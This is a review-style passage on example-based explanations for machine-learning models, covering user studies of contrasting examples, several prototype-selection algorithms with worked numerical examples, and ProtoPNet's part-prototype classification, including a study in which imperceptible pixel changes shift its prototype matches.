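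One of their experiments varied the number of reference images and whether people also saw photographs that barely activated the feature map. People were right 73% of the time with a single strongly activating photograph, and 91% of the time with nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating ones. The 23 participants each answered 20 questions per condition, giving 460 answers per condition, compared with about 18 in the MMD-critic pilot.

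The rise from 73% to 91% reflects both the added contrast and the use of 18 images instead of one. Borowski and colleagues report that more images and added contrast each tended to improve accuracy. Three participants also said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.

This is probably the best evidence that contrasting examples help people predict part of a model, but the task made contrast unusually useful. The wrong answer was always a photograph that activated the feature map very little, so the contrasting images showed people what wrong answers looked like. Borowski and colleagues chose extreme photographs to test how well people could do under the best conditions, and planned to test more similar pairs later. Their contrasting images also differ from criticisms. A criticism of a set of spaniel photographs could be a spaniel in a hat, whereas a weakly activating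 image is more like a photograph with no spaniel in it.

Someone checking a model's answer may do better with typical examples of a class than with the examples closest to the item being classified. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 people to judge whether a model had correctly classified handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they were unlikely to know. Half of the model's 36 answers were wrong. Each digit came with three examples from the class the model had predicted. One group saw the digit's nearest neighbours, and the other saw examples closer to the typical form of the class.

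Typical examples made people more suspicious of the model's wrong answers but not of its right ones. When the model was wrong, people shown typical examples rated its answer 2.49 out of 5 for correctness on average, compared with 2.83 for people shown nearest neighbours, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. When the model was right, the ratings were almost identical, at 4.33 and 4.35.

If the model mistakes a badly written 4 for a 6, a search for the nearest 6s will find the ones that look most like this 4, which will make the mistake look reasonable. An ordinary 6 makes the mismatch easier to see.

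### Finding an example convincing

Research on case-based reasoning has also asked which past case best convinces someone that a prediction is right. Bridge and Cummins (2005), in *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, use the example of telling a friend who has had eight units of alcohol that she has drunk too much to drive. The nearest past case might be a similar woman who was over the limit after eight and a half units, but your friend could reply that she has had less. A similar woman who was over the limit after six units is a stronger argument, because your friend has had more. This case lies closer to the boundary between being under and over the limit.

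Doyle and colleagues tested this idea in 2004. Bridge and Cummins report that an expert compared the two kinds of case for nine predictions and preferred the one nearer the boundary eight times. The exception was a prediction for which the nearest case was identical to the new one. This result fits the argument well, but it comes from only one expert and nine predictions.

Doyle and colleagues' method also needs an expert to define, for each feature and outcome, which values make a good explanation. Bridge and Cummins designed a method that avoids this work. Its simplest version finds a past case that is similar to the new one but had the opposite outcome, then finds the case with the predicted outcome that is most similar to that opposite case. They tested it on records of 127 drinkers from Dublin pubs whom researchers had breathalysed. Thirty staff and students from their department compared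 pairs of explanations. Twenty-seven found the simple method's case more convincing, and two preferred the case from Doyle and colleagues' method.

Both of those methods look for cases near the boundary, so comparing them doesn't show whether such cases are better than the nearest cases. Bridge and Cummins also used only correct predictions. If a case near the boundary is just as convincing when the prediction is wrong, it will make errors harder to catch. The argument also depends on knowing whether a change in a feature makes an outcome more or less likely. People know that drinking more alcohol makes a person more likely to be over the limit, but few people who can't read Kannada would know which changes to a stroke make a digit more like a 6.

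In a later study, *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, Doyle and Cunningham tested their system in a clinic. It advised on treating bronchiolitis, a lung infection in young children, and supported its advice with past cases. They found that the explanations made the system more useful to practitioners. But the system also displayed text about the relevant features of each case and an estimate of its confidence, so the cases may not account for all of the benefit.

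A near miss, which lies just on the other side of the boundary, is the opposite kind of contrast. Patrick Winston introduced near misses into AI in 1970 to help a program learn concepts such as "arch". Two pillars that touch each other, with a roof on top, are almost an arch, and they show that the gap matters. Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, asked 73 people to rate four kinds of explanation for what makes someone a grandfather and what makes a structure an arch. For "grandfather", the near miss was a grandmother and the far miss was a grandson. The average ratings, from 1 to 5, depended heavily on the purpose:

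| Concept and purpose | Rule | Example | Near miss | Far miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather: understanding the general concept | 4.97 | 4.52 | 2.93 | 2.19 |
| Grandfather: understanding what it excludes | 2.95 | 2.62 | 4.30 | 3.67 |
| Arch: understanding the general concept | 4.45 | 4.70 | 2.70 | 2.36 |
| Arch: understanding what it excludes | 3.25 | 2.73 | 3.95 | 3.82 |

People also chose between pairs of explanations. For the arch, they most often preferred an example with a near miss, while for the grandfather they preferred a rule with an example. This supports showing a contrasting example together with an ordinary one, at least for things people can see.

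The participants already understood the concepts, such as "grandfather", so their helpfulness ratings don't show whether the explanations would help someone learn a new one. Rabold and colleagues plausibly suggest that near misses could help people avoid wrongly including things in a category, but they didn't test this. The ratings for exclusion are unsurprising, because the near-miss explanation for "grandfather" stated that the person was "NOT your grandfather".

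The largest of these studies took place on QuickDraw, a website where people draw something and a neural network tries to recognise it. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, showed 1,150 users drawings from the network's training data. If the network failed to recognise someone's avocado, typical examples would be other people's drawings of avocados, and look-alikes would be similar drawings of other things, such as pears.

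After the network failed, seeing typical examples led people to rate both the network and their own understanding more highly. Seeing look-alikes did not always raise these ratings, and Cai and colleagues suggest that surprise may be one reason.

This doesn't show that typical examples explain the network better. Their effect on perceived capability appeared just after the network had got something wrong. Perhaps people compared their drawing with good drawings of avocados and decided, correctly, that theirs was bad. But they could equally have blamed themselves for the network's mistake. The look-alikes showed which objects the network might confuse, which should perhaps have lowered people's opinion of it. Ratings of understanding and capability can't separate these possibilities. Asking people to predict which new drawings the network would recognise would be a much better test.

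## What changes when prototypes are chosen in other ways?

MMD-critic selects prototypes whose distribution matches that of the data, and it weights each prototype equally. Other methods define a good set of prototypes differently, and the definition affects whether a rare group gets a prototype and what a viewer can infer from the number of prototypes a group has.

### Covering each class with balls

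Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, work with data that already have labels. They draw a ball of fixed radius $\varepsilon$ around each prototype, and a prototype covers every point inside its ball. A good set covers most points of its own class and few points of other classes, with as few prototypes as possible. They write this as an integer program:

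$$\min_{\alpha,\,\xi,\,\eta}\ \ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\xi_i + \eta_i\right) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{j} \alpha_j^{(l)}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j:\,x_i \in B(x_j)} \alpha_j^{(y_i)} \ge 1-\xi_i, \qquad \sum_{l \ne y_i}\ \sum_{j:\,x_i \in B(x_j)} \alpha_j^{(l)} \le \eta_i, \qquad \alpha_j^{(l)} \in \{0,1\},\ \ \xi_i,\eta_i \ge 0$$

Here $B(x_j)$ is the ball around point $x_j$, $y_i$ is the label of point $x_i$, and $\alpha_j^{(l)}$ is 1 if $x_j$ is a prototype for class $l$. If no prototype of the right class lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x_i$, the first constraint forces $\xi_i$ to be 1, which adds 1 to the total. The second constraint makes $\eta_i$ at least as large as the number of wrong-class prototypes within $\varepsilon$, so a point near three of them adds 3. Each prototype also adds $\lambda$. Bien and Tibshirani usually set $\lambda$ to $1/n$ for $n$ points, so this term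 mostly breaks ties, and the user only has to choose $\varepsilon$.

When the points 0, 1, 2 and 10 are again all in one class and the radius is 1.5, the program chooses 1 and 10 as prototypes. The ball around 1 covers 0, 1 and 2, and the point 10 needs its own prototype. If we add a second class with points at 2.3 and 2.4, the ball around 1 would wrongly cover both, so the program replaces 1 with 0 and leaves the point 2 uncovered. The second class gets no prototype, so a viewer would see no example of a class that makes up a third of the data. A ball around either point in that class would cover both, but it would also cover 1 and 2, and the gain of 2 is less than the penalty of 2 plus $\lambda$.

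Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, so Bien and Tibshirani give two approximate methods. One lets each $\alpha$ and $\xi$ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. Standard software can solve it, but this can take a lot of time and memory on large datasets. The method then treats each value as a probability, draws a zero or one from it several times, and sets the variable to 1 if any draw was 1. The resulting objective value is at most $2\log n_l$ times the best possible for a class with $n_l$ points. For the 1,194 zeros in their digit data, that factor is about 14.

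They prefer the other method, a greedy search that repeatedly adds the prototype with the largest gain. The gain is the number of points the prototype newly covers, minus the number it wrongly covers, minus $\lambda$. They give no guarantee for this method but report that it does about as well in practice. It also puts the prototypes in a natural order. On 7,291 handwritten digits, the first prototype was a 1 that covered 986 of the 1,005 ones and only four images of other digits.

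The set with the lowest test error had 3,372 prototypes. Labelling each test image by its nearest prototype gave 2.49% errors, compared with 3.09% when all 7,291 images served as prototypes. Bien and Tibshirani acknowledge that they picked this set by its test error, so 2.49% slightly understates the error to expect on new images. The set contains only seven ones but 661 of the 731 twos. People write the digit 1 in much the same way, so a few balls cover nearly all the examples. In this method, the number of prototypes in a class reflects how varied the class is, not how common it is.

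A set of 3,372 prototypes is far too large to look through, and most of them add little to the summary because each one after the first 458 covered only itself. Setting $\lambda$ above 1 would have stopped the search before that point. For human readers, Bien and Tibshirani show the first 88 and arrange them on a map that places similar digits close together.

The method copes better with a rare class in their protein data, where 45 of 1,708 proteins belong to a particular family. It kept 26 of those 45 and 907 of the other 1,663, which is a little over half of each. But their chart of the 45 shows some groups with no prototype, because too many proteins of the other class lie within the radius. (The text seems to swap the names of the two classes at this point.)

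### Letting the weights differ

Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, return to unlabelled data and to maximum mean discrepancy. They drop the requirement that every prototype count equally and give each one a weight, which can't be negative. The weights maximise

$$l(w) = w^\top \mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^\top K w$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average similarity of candidate $j$ to the data and $K$ holds the similarities among the candidates. As in MMD-critic's score, the first term measures relevancy and the second redundancy. If all $m$ weights are $1/m$, this is exactly half of MMD-critic's score.

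At each step, ProtoDash adds the candidate with the largest entry in the gradient, $\mu - Kw$, which is how fast the score would rise as that candidate's weight increased from zero. It then recalculates all the weights. A slower version, ProtoGreedy, works out the best weights for every possible addition before choosing one.

For the four points with $k(x,y) = e^{-(x-y)^2}$, the gradient starts at 0.35 at 0 and 2, 0.43 at 1, and 0.25 at 10. ProtoDash picks 1 and gives it a weight of 0.43. The gradient then falls to 0.19 at 0 and 2, because 1 partly represents them, but stays at 0.25 at 10. So 10 becomes the second prototype, with a weight of 0.25. The weights don't add up to 1 because the prototype at 1 has a similarity of only 0.37 to 0 and 2.

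Adjustable weights also fix a problem with MMD-critic. With the wider kernel, $e^{-0.01(x-y)^2}$, it selected 2 as the prototype and its neighbour 1 as the criticism. ProtoDash gives the prototype at 2 a weight of 0.87 instead of 1. The gradient is then close to zero at 0 and 1 but 0.13 at 10, so ProtoDash selects 10 next.

The weighted score isn't submodular, but it is weakly submodular. To check this, add several items to a set one at a time, each to the original set, and total their separate gains. Then divide by the gain from adding them all together. For a submodular score this ratio is always at least 1. For a weakly submodular score it can be lower, but never below some positive number $\gamma$. The standard result then guarantees ProtoGreedy a share of at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the best score. For ProtoDash, Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi prove a weaker bound:

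$$f(\text{ProtoDash's set}) \ \ge\ \left(1 - e^{-\frac{3c}{4C}\gamma}\right) f(\text{best set})$$

Here $f$ is the score of a set with its best weights, and $c$ and $C$ depend on the smallest and largest eigenvalues of parts of $K$. The guarantee holds for any positive definite kernel, which improves on MMD-critic's conditions. But near-duplicates make it almost useless. If two photographs have a similarity of 0.99, $c$ is at most 0.01 and the guaranteed share falls below 1%. Actual performance can be much better. On the four points, ProtoDash finds the best pair and gets 98% of the best score for a set of three.

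ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. The largest experiment used data on about 80 million customers of a retailer, including about 2 million in its loyalty group. The researchers chose about 1.5 million regular customers who best represented the loyalty members and trained a model on both groups. The model predicted the earlier spending of 9,878 customers who had since become loyalty members, with clearly lower error than models trained on other selections or on all customers.

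A person can't look through 1.5 million prototypes, so that result is about choosing training data. A more relevant result comes from the 100 prototypes with the highest weights. The researchers showed these to the retailer's experts, who reported that 83 of the 100 became loyalty customers the next year. Only about one regular customer in 8,000 had done so the year before. However, the prototypes' weighted average number of visits was in the top 1% for regular customers, so a simple list of the most frequent visitors might also have found many future loyalty customers. The researchers don't report that comparison.

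In an experiment on handwritten digits, 200 prototypes were chosen from 1,500 images to represent a separate target set, in which one digit was made more and more common. ProtoDash was slightly less accurate than k-medoids when the digits were balanced and much more accurate when one digit dominated. This is to be expected, since the prototypes chosen by k-medoids and MMD-critic didn't depend on the target.

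The third test used 40 health questionnaires from the US Centers for Disease Control. The researchers chose ten prototypes from each and ranked the questionnaires by how well their prototypes represented the others. The top ten matched a public-health expert's list more closely than other methods' rankings did. The best match for the income questionnaire was the one on early childhood, which the researchers connected to a study of falling social mobility. That is weak support, because similar patterns of answers don't show that childhood affects income, and it is easy to find a study that fits a result after seeing it.

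### Are the least important prototypes criticisms?

Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi say that their framework also finds criticisms, which they describe as the "farthest (or least weighted) examples from our prototypes". These are different, because the prototypes may not represent an example that is far from all of them well, while an example with a low weight is itself a prototype and represents its own part of the data.

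The gradient is the witness function with learned weights in place of equal ones, so it measures how badly the prototypes represent each point. Once ProtoDash has found the best weights, the gradient is zero at every prototype whose weight is above zero. With 1 and 10 as prototypes, 10 has the lower weight, but the gradient there is zero, so the set represents it perfectly. The poorly represented points are 0 and 2, where the gradient is 0.19.

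The lowest-weighted prototype also changes as the set grows. If the third prototype is 0, the weights become 0.35 for 1, 0.25 for 10 and 0.22 for 0, so 0 would now be the criticism. With all four points in the set, every weight is 0.25, so none is lowest. A low weight can still help a viewer by marking a small group or a partial duplicate, but it doesn't mean that the other examples represent that part of the data poorly. The natural criticism in ProtoDash is the candidate with the highest gradient when the search stops, which is the prototype it would have added next.

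### Matching every point to a prototype

Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra (2021), in *SPOT*, replace maximum mean discrepancy with optimal transport. Imagine each data point as a customer who needs a delivery and each prototype as a warehouse. The transport cost is the total distance that the goods travel under the best plan. SPOT chooses the warehouses and also how much stock each one holds, so every customer can simply use the nearest warehouse. With similarity $S_{ij} = \beta - \text{distance}$, where $\beta$ is larger than any distance in the data, the score of a set $P$ is

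$$f(P) = \sum_j q_j \max_{i \in P} S_{ij}$$

where $q_j$ is the weight of data point $j$, normally $1/n$. A prototype's own weight is the share of the data that is nearest to it. When the prototypes come from the same dataset that they represent, this is k-medoids. On the four points, the best pair is 1 and 10, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

This score is submodular and monotone without any condition on the kernel, so greedy search gets at least 63% of the best value. The guarantee is weaker in terms of distance. On the four points, even with $\beta$ as low as it can go (just over 10), the best pair scores about 9.5, and 63% of that is 6. Every pair scores at least 6, including 0 and 1, even though the point at 10 is then nine units from its nearest prototype.

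SPOT was more accurate than ProtoDash and MMD-critic at classifying digits and ImageNet photographs by their nearest prototype. On ImageNet it took 55 seconds, compared with 911 for ProtoDash and 711 for MMD-critic. A faster variant, which keeps the few candidates that are the nearest match for the most data points, took 0.06 seconds. But when one class made up between 20% and 80% of the target data, this variant picked mostly from that class and its accuracy fell.

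Another test chose prototypes from one source of images, such as Amazon product photographs, to represent images from another, such as webcam pictures. With 20 prototypes, SPOT averaged 86% accuracy over twelve such pairs, against 73% for MMD-critic and 72% for ProtoDash. Part of the gap arises because SPOT uses a step that moves each prototype to the average position of the target images matched to it. With the same step, MMD-critic reached 77% and ProtoDash 75%. After this step, the classifier compares images with an average, so its accuracy is only indirect evidence about the photograph a person would see.

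Gurumoorthy and colleagues then use a witness function like MMD-critic's to find one criticism for each digit. They show the pictures, which look unusual, but don't test them on people.

### Equal weights and small groups

A summary that leaves out small groups may be unfair as well as incomplete. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) cites evidence that explanations in general tend to be worse for demographic minorities. For prototypes, one suspected cause is unequal weighting. *UniPROT* (Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) points out that k-medoids gives some prototypes much more weight than others, and that minority classes often get the low-weight ones. Those prototypes contribute little to the total score, so the search can choose poor ones with little effect on it. The paper also argues that people find unequal weights hard to interpret,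 but doesn't test this.

UniPROT, the method of Chanda and colleagues, uses optimal transport but requires every prototype to ship the same amount. The resulting score has increasing returns, which rules out the usual guarantee for greedy search. Chanda and colleagues get round this by changing the score for sets that don't yet have all their prototypes. If the user wants $k$ prototypes for $n$ data points, each prototype ships exactly one unit and each data point can receive at most $k/n$ units. Early prototypes ship to the points that match them best. Some of those points are already full when later prototypes are added, so the returns diminish. Once there are $k$ prototypes, every point is full and the new score equals the original one. Greedy search therefore gets at least 63% of the best score for the original problem too. A faster version estimates each gain without reassigning earlier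 shipments and has a guarantee of $1 - e^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is close to 0 if some candidate is very unlike part of the data.

In the experiments, the candidate prototypes came equally from all classes, but the data they had to represent were imbalanced. In one digit test, two of the ten classes each made up 5% of the data. Nearest-prototype classification was more accurate on the minority classes with UniPROT's prototypes than with those from k-medoids, for both digits and photographs. Chanda and colleagues say that this improvement didn't reduce accuracy on the majority classes.

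They also used UniPROT to choose training examples for language models. They fine-tuned a small model, Phi-3, on mathematics problems from 14 sources of very different sizes, keeping half of each batch of 128. The model averaged 62.7% on six tests, compared with 61.0% for the best competing selection method and 59.5% when it trained on whole batches. On three language tasks, the lead over the same competitor was only 0.3 points. These averages show that the selections are useful for training, but they don't show whether the gains came from the smaller sources.

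Equal weights give each group a number of prototypes roughly in proportion to its size. This helps a class that makes up 5% of the data if there are 100 prototypes, but a group smaller than one prototype's share can do worse than it would with free weights. On the four points with two prototypes, each prototype must represent two points. If 10 is a prototype, it has to represent 2 as well, at a distance of 8. The total distance for the pair 1 and 10 is then the same as for 1 and 2, which leaves 10 out, although 1 and 10 was clearly the best pair with free weights. Free weights would also suit the archivist's disk better, because SPOT could include one X-ray with a weight of 0.1%, which would show the archivist both that X-rays exist and that they are rare.

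### Using a model's own similarity

All these methods need a measure of similarity. Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest*, take theirs from a trained random forest rather than from the raw features. Each tree in the forest sorts data points into its end branches, or leaves, through a series of tests on their features. In the simplest version, the similarity of two points is the share of trees in which they end up in the same leaf. Two loan applicants whose ages differ by thirty years can therefore be very similar if the forest rarely uses age.

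Yampolsky and colleagues mainly use a refined version of the similarity that weights the trees so that the similarities can reproduce the forest's predictions. They choose prototypes in each class with k-medoids or by looking for dense regions. Their criticisms are the points with the highest signed values of the witness function.

They tested how well the nearest prototype predicted the true class, using the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error and is 1 for a perfect classifier. With k-medoids, changing only the similarity measure had a large effect on some datasets:

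| Dataset | Euclidean distance | Refined forest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Blood alcohol | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| German credit | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Investment funds | 0.33 | 0.55 |

The forest had an advantage because it learned from the labels which features to compare. Its prototypes are relevant to the model for the same reason, and they may change if the forest is retrained, unlike medoids of the raw data. But the F1 score measures agreement with the true labels. A better test of whether the prototypes explain the forest would be to count how often the nearest prototype agrees with the forest's prediction, especially when the forest is wrong.

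The evidence for the criticisms is weaker. On the diabetes data, they scored 94 on a measure of how unusual a point is, while the prototypes scored 19. But the method chose the criticisms because they were poorly represented, so they would score higher almost by definition. The most useful example comes from data on 4,002 investment funds in three categories, where a criticism drew attention to a small group of "Large Growth" funds that lay closer to the other categories than to their own.

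### How hard is it to find the best set?

Greedy search missed the best three prototypes for the four points under MMD-critic. Kirk (2026), in *A Bayesian Approach to Low-Discrepancy Subset Selection*, proves that choosing the best equally weighted subset under maximum mean discrepancy is NP-hard, so no fast method can always find it unless P = NP. *Optimizing Kernel Discrepancies via Subset Selection* (2025) had left this as a conjecture. The proof represents a choice of $m$ points by a list $z$ of zeros and ones. The squared discrepancy is then a quadratic formula in $z$:

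$$m^2 D^2 = m^2 C - 2m\, b^\top z + z^\top K z$$

Here $b$ holds each point's average similarity to the target, $K$ holds the similarities between points, and $C$ is a constant. Minimising such formulas with a fixed number of ones is known to be NP-hard. Kirk shows how to turn any case of that problem into a choice of points by building a kernel with the right values.

The theorem has two limits when applied to prototype selection. First, the kernel is part of the problem's input and can be artificial, so the result doesn't show that the problem is hard with a Gaussian kernel. Second, the theorem's target is a uniform distribution over a cube, whereas MMD-critic's target is the dataset itself, which makes $b$ depend on $K$.

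An example closes the second gap. Suppose every photograph has exactly three neighbours, with a similarity of 1/4 to each, 1 to itself and 0 to everything else. These values form a valid kernel matrix. Every photograph has the same average similarity to the dataset, so the best set of $m$ prototypes is one with the fewest neighbouring pairs. Deciding whether some set of $m$ photographs has no such pairs is the independent-set problem on a network with three links per node, which is NP-hard.

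Particular instances of a problem that is hard in general can still have good solutions. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that exact solvers for many such problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware. Small datasets may therefore be solvable exactly. For larger ones, swapping a chosen point for an unchosen one whenever that helps can improve on greedy search with little extra computation. In the four-point example, greedy search ended with 0, 1 and 10, and replacing 1 with 2 gives the best set.

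Kirk proposes a more elaborate search that predicts which subsets are worth scoring. When choosing 25 points from 1,000, it did better than swapping after each had scored 100 subsets. But this discrepancy is quick to calculate, so swapping could probably score many more subsets in the same time.

### How the choices change the picture

The methods differ in what they ask for and what they give back:

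| Method | What it optimises | Labels needed? | Weights | Criticisms | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set cover | Few uncovered or wrongly covered points within a radius | Yes | None | None | Cost within a logarithmic factor for the rounding version; none stated for the greedy one |
| MMD-critic | Maximum mean discrepancy | No | Equal | Largest witness values, with a diversity term | 63%, under extremely strict conditions that fail at the first step |
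| ProtoDash | Maximum mean discrepancy with free weights | No | Learned | "Farthest" or lowest-weighted examples | $1 - e^{-3c\gamma/4C}$, tiny with near-duplicates |
| SPOT | Distance from each point to its nearest prototype | No | Share of the data served | Witness function | 63% of the similarity score |
| UniPROT | Transport distance with equal shares | No | Equal | None | 63%, or $1 - e^{-\alpha}$ for the fast version |
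| Forest similarity | k-medoids or density within each class | Yes | None | Largest signed witness values | None stated |

Methods that choose the same examples can still give a viewer different impressions of the data if they weight the examples differently. MMD-critic, ProtoDash and SPOT all choose 1 and 10 from the four points. The point 10 is a quarter of the data, but MMD-critic weights both examples equally, which suggests that 10 represents half. ProtoDash's weights, rescaled to add up to 1, give it 37%, and only SPOT's give it 25%. If a screen shows two photographs side by side without weights, a viewer will probably assume that each represents half the data, whichever method chose them.

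The choice of distance measure can change the number of prototypes. Bien and Tibshirani ran their method on several small datasets with Euclidean distance and with the sum of the absolute differences, using cross-validation to set the radius each time. With the second measure, the number of prototypes for types of glass fell from 34 to 17, and the error rose from 37% to 48%. For heart disease, the number fell from six to four and the error fell from 21% to 13%, a difference of only about seven patients. Neither distance was better on every dataset. Someone reading the two sets of prototypes would get different ideas of how many kinds of glass sample or heart patient there are.

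The rule for setting the number of prototypes matters just as much. Yampolsky and colleagues chose the number that gave the best F1 score, and for handwritten 4s and 9s two prototypes were enough, one of each digit. Bien and Tibshirani's most accurate set, for a different collection that included all ten digits, has 324 fours. The forest's similarity measure ignores most differences that don't help to tell a 4 from a 9, so a single 4 can stand for all of them. The two prototypes are a good summary of what the forest needs to separate the digits, but they would give a viewer almost no idea of the different ways people write a 4.

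## When a neural network classifies by prototypes, do people see the same resemblance?

Some neural networks have to compare an input with prototypes to make a prediction, whereas a random forest doesn't use the prototypes that Yampolsky and colleagues chose to represent its data. Showing a person the network's comparisons therefore shows part of how it made the prediction, unlike a post-hoc explanation, which someone produces afterwards for a model that decided in another way. But the network compares lists of numbers, while the person compares pictures. If the two comparisons disagree, the person can look at the right prototype and still misunderstand why it mattered.

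### Prototypes of whole images

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an early network of this kind, which classifies handwritten digits. An encoder compresses each image of 784 pixels into a code of 40 numbers, and a decoder turns a code back into an image. The network also learns 15 prototypes, which are codes of the same length. To classify a digit, it calculates the squared distance from the digit's code to each prototype, multiplies the distances by learned weights, and adds them up to get a score for each class. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The decoder can also turn the prototypes into images for people to look at.

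Training minimises a weighted sum of four quantities:

- the classification error;
- the difference between each image and its decoded version;
- the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest training code, which makes the prototypes look like real images;
- the average squared distance from each training code to the nearest prototype, which spreads the prototypes over the data.

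When Li and colleagues left out the third quantity in an experiment with pictures of cars, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like cars. Leaving out the fourth made some prototypes nearly identical to each other.

The digit network was 99.22% accurate on new images, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar design, so using prototypes lost almost no accuracy on this easy task. The weights are harder to interpret than the pictures. The prototype that looks like a 9 has a weight of −18.10 for the class 9, so an image far from that prototype loses a lot of its score for 9. The network works largely by elimination. Someone who saw only the picture of the prototype that looks like a 2 would probably guess wrong about what it does, because its weight for 2 is only −2.69, compared with −4.82 for 7 and −4.14 for 8.

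The decoder gives a reason to expect resemblance. Li and colleagues argue that if the decoder is continuous, two very close codes should decode to similar-looking images. If it also reconstructs images accurately, then an image whose code is very close to a prototype should look like the prototype's picture. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *This Looks Like That* that the decoder failed to produce realistic prototypes from natural photographs. They dropped it, so their network lacks this reason to expect resemblance.

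### How ProtoPNet scores a bird

Their network, ProtoPNet, was the first prominent part-prototype network, meaning an image classifier that compares regions of an input with learned prototype regions. Its main test was a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph, 224 pixels on each side, into a grid of 7 by 7 cells called a feature map. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describe roughly that part of the photograph.
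2. The network has ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all. Each is a list of the same length as a cell's. The network calculates the squared distance from every prototype to every one of the 49 cells.
3. It converts the distances into similarity scores and keeps the highest score for each prototype.
4. It multiplies the 2,000 scores by weights and adds them up to get a total for each species. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

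For a prototype $p$ and cells $z$, the similarity score is

$$g_p = \max_{z}\ \log \frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 for similarity to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 for similarity to the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If $\epsilon$ is very small, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

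To turn this into a complete classifier for two species, suppose that each has one more prototype, a wing:

| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity | Weight for clay-coloured | Weight for Brewer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured head | 0.02 | 3.95 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Clay-coloured wing | 0.16 | 2.00 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Brewer's head | 0.31 | 1.45 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Brewer's wing | 0.11 | 2.30 | −0.5 | 1 |

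The weights are ProtoPNet's starting values. The total for the clay-coloured sparrow is 3.95 + 2.00 − 0.5 × (1.45 + 2.30) = 4.08. The total for Brewer's sparrow is 1.45 + 2.30 − 0.5 × (3.95 + 2.00) = 0.78. Softmax gives the clay-coloured sparrow a probability of 96%. The wing score is slightly higher for the wrong species, but the difference in the head scores outweighs it. A person can follow all of this arithmetic, which is the main attraction of the method.

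### Training and projection

Training has three stages. In the first, the weights stay fixed while the network learns its features and prototypes. It minimises the classification error plus weighted versions of two other terms, a clustering loss and a separation loss:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p \in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z \in x_i} \lVert z-p \rVert^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p \notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z \in x_i} \lVert z-p \rVert^2$$

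Here $z \in x_i$ means a cell from the feature map of image $i$, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for that image's species. The clustering loss is low when each image has at least one cell close to a prototype of its own species, and the separation loss is low when every cell is far from the prototypes of other species. If the sparrow were a training image, it would add 0.02 to the first sum and −0.11 to the second, so training would push its wing and the Brewer's wing prototype apart.

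At the end of this stage, a prototype is only a list of numbers. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the closest cell from any training photograph of its species. To get the prototype's picture from that photograph, the software enlarges the 7-by-7 grid of similarities to the photograph's size and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values.

Projection could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that it won't change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class leads by enough. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a lead of at least 13.9, or odds of about a million to one. The accuracy of the finished network is therefore better evidence that projection does little harm.

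In the third stage, training adjusts the weights and pushes those between a prototype and other species towards zero, to avoid reasoning of the form "it's an A because it doesn't look like a B". If those weights were exactly zero, the sparrow's totals would be 5.95 and 3.75, and its probability would fall to 90%.

The finished networks were 76% to 80% accurate on cropped bird photographs, depending on the convolutional network inside them. The same convolutional networks without prototypes were 75% to 82% accurate. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes to look at.

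The species labels are the only human judgments in this procedure. Projection guarantees that each prototype's picture comes from a real photograph of the right species, but training doesn't test whether the region matched to that prototype in a new photograph looks like the picture.

### Small changes that people can't see

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that ProtoPNet's explanations work only if the network gives two regions a high similarity score when they look alike to a person, and only then. They tested both conditions on the bird photographs.

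In the first test, they took a prototype that the network had sensibly matched to a bird's head. An algorithm then changed the pixels in small patches of the photograph, by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, to lower the similarity at the head and raise it somewhere else. The changes were too small to see. In their examples, the network still named the right species, but it now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a high score. They also attacked the five highest-scoring prototypes in each of 200 photographs. The algorithm moved the match for at least one of the five in 99.5% of photographs for one network and 93% for another.

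This test shows that a high score doesn't guarantee resemblance, but not how often ordinary photographs produce absurd matches, because most image-recognition networks are vulnerable to noise designed to fool them. Training the networks on deliberately altered images reduced the success rates to 34% and 27%, but also lowered their accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76% to 56% and from 80% to 59%.

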